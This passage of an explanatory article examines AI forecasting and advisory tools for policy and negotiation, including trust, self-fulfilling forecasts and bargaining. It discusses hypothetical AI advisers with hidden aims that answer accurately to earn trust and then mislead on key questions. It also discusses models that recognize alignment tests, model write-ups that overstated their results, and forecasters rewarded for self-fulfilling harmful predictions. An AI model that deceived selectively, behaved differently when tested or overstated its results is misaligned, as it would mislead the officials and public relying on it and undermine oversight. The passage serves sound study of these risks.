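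Even if AI could build the tools quickly, someone would have to provide the computing power. According to Globaia, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing power for safety work in one week of July 2026. That figure understates the share, because the company counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. Still, tools for governments and negotiators would have to compete for computing power with work on improving the company's next model. Forethought therefore recommends persuading companies and governments now to set aside computing power for these tools.

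Forethought warns that starting early also carries a risk, because a mediocre tool could win people's trust before better ones exist and then be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself over rivals. But Forethought argues that some tool will get this advantage whenever people start, and it favors tools that outsiders can audit.

Finnveden gives a political reason to start early. People who believe they are right expect a truthful method to support them, so they may back it before they see its results. Rival parties might agree on a forecasting system today, but one party would probably object once the system predicted that the party's main policy would fail.

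### Who else would gain

Grid operators could use a system to learn when an attack is likely, but attackers could use the same system to learn when the operators are least prepared. Negotiators who use a model to find terms a rival will accept could also use it to find the worst terms the rival will accept. Whether a tool improves the overall outcome depends on what each side does with it. If grid operators patch a weakness, better forecasts no longer help attackers exploit it. But if two traders bet against each other, whatever one gains from a better forecast, the other loses.

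Access to AI tools is unlikely to be equal. AI companies use their strongest models before releasing them, and a stronger agent can get better deals without the other side noticing. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money or political influence, then use that money or influence to stay ahead. Finnveden thinks AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful tools at about the same time so that they can check one another. Publishing forecasts would help, but a government would be unlikely to publish forecasts of a rival's next move.

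Conversations with AI can also shift people's political views, and a manipulator can use this as easily as an honest adviser. A minister with expert staff may be harder to persuade than a member of the public, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Finnveden would like AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. Finnveden suggests testing an AI adviser by having people answer questions on a subject after discussing related topics with it. If they do worse than people who didn't use it, it may be misleading them, even if they found it helpful. Finnveden also suggests checking whether it tells different audiences contradictory things, which a single user could hardly notice.

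### Trust where nobody can check the answer

A good record on checkable questions is evidence that an adviser will answer similar questions well. Suppose an adviser gives misleading answers to 1% of questions, chosen at random. An audit of 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one misleading answer. But if the adviser misleads people only about whether to give AI systems more power, an audit of 300 forecasts about elections and oil prices would include none of the misleading answers.

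An adviser could fail in this way without any hidden aim. Developers can train it on election forecasts by checking them against the results, but for a question about the next 30 years they have to rely on people's judgment of its reasoning. Forethought warns that this could reward answers that are convincing rather than true, and that developers and users might not notice. In Epoch's invention test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, and the researchers could tell only because they had measured the results themselves.

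A more serious possibility is that an AI system has aims of its own. Such a system would have good reason to answer ordinary questions accurately, because accuracy earns trust. It could then mislead people on the few questions where their decisions would affect its aims. There is no evidence that current forecasting systems do this, but a good record in contests can't rule it out.

Tests of a model's behavior could help, but they work less well if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all 100 test cases but suspects a test in 90 of them, only the other 10 show how it behaves without that suspicion.

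A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it would behave worse outside a test, since it might suspect tests everywhere and behave well everywhere. But recent models are getting better at telling tests of capability from tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended. METR's *Notes* describe a comparison of 36 capability tests with 19 alignment tests. Models often recognized the alignment tests because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

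Forecasting contests are less affected, because the questions are real and a system can score well only by being accurate. But a system could tell a contest question from a minister's request. Testers could make the two harder to tell apart by including real requests from officials in the contest and scoring those whose answers become known.

To find out whether AI advice on longer-term questions can be trusted, Finnveden suggests running tests with forecasts about the next year. Researchers would instruct an AI adviser to mislead people as subtly as possible and see whether those people notice. If they accepted terrible forecasts, researchers should assume that an AI with hidden aims could also mislead people about the distant future. Such an AI could probably mislead them on short-term questions too, in rare situations that it recognized as important.

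People could also compare AI advisers that rival groups had trained separately. If the advisers agree on a politically charged question, deliberate bias by either group is less likely to explain their answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the advisers use the same underlying model, because they may share its errors or aims.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A widely trusted forecast can change the outcome, which also makes it harder to score. Suppose an AI system correctly forecasts that an attack on a power grid has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts on the forecast. The operators see the forecast and strengthen their defenses, which lowers the chance by 0.6 percentage points for each point forecast, from 40% to 16%. The forecast then looks too high, even though it was a useful warning.

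The system could instead publish the forecast that will be correct once people react to it. In this example that forecast is 25%, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. But the operators would prepare less than they would after a 40% warning, so an attack would be more likely.

Other forecasts come true because people believe them. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. If a trusted system puts the chance above 50%, they withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 95%. The system would therefore be correct whether it forecast 20% or 95%.

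The harmful forecast gets the better (lower) expected Brier score. A correct forecast p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A system trained to minimize its Brier score could therefore learn to cause bank failures. Honest forecasts are guaranteed the best expected score only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Developers could avoid this incentive by training only on forecasts that nobody sees until the outcome is known.

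Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before self-fulfilling forecasts became a serious problem. That is probably right for most subjects, but a forecast about AI policy may need to influence only a few people to change the outcome. If funders believe a forecast that a treaty has a 1% chance and withdraw their support, the treaty becomes even less likely. A forecast that a rival will soon reach takeoff could make a government race harder, and the rival might then speed up in response.

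### Disputes that better information would not settle

Accurate, trusted forecasts help most when people disagree because they expect different outcomes. Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects a war to be worth 70 − 10 = 60. B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50. Together they expect 110 from war, but the territory is worth only 100, so no division of it can give both countries what they expect from fighting.

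When two countries dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10, a forecast they both trust can help them find a deal that is better than fighting. If it gives country A a 55% chance of winning, A expects 45 from a war and country B expects 35, so both do better with any division that gives A between 45 and 65. Forecasts could help in this way only if leaders believed them over their own generals.

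Better forecasts can also make a conflict more likely. Suppose B learns from a forecast that A's chance of winning will rise to 85% next year. B would then expect only 5 from a war, so A could demand up to 95 of the territory. If B fights now, it can expect 35. A may promise not to demand more later, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. Without the forecast, B might have accepted a deal. A country that expects its rival to reach takeoff first could face the same choice between fighting now and accepting worse terms later.

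Finnveden's "unforced errors" are mistakes caused by poor information, but the main AI companies are at least partly aware of the danger. Owen and Bye note that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and that many people, including the companies themselves, say self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Company leaders may still underestimate the risk, and better forecasts would help if they do. But a leader who judges the risk correctly may continue because competitors would continue anyway.

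OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes work on shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

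Better analysis could help find a measure without this gap. But each company would still want to know that its competitors reported their figures honestly, and some might prefer no limits because they expected to win the race. A negotiator could offer such a company something in return for slowing down, but if it valued winning more than anything the others could offer, no deal would be possible.

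Forethought suggests using AI arms inspectors to check compliance, since they could examine secret facilities without leaking what they saw. Human inspectors remember what they see, which is one reason states refuse to let them in. But both sides would have to trust the same AI inspector, and each would worry that the other had secretly trained it to overlook violations.
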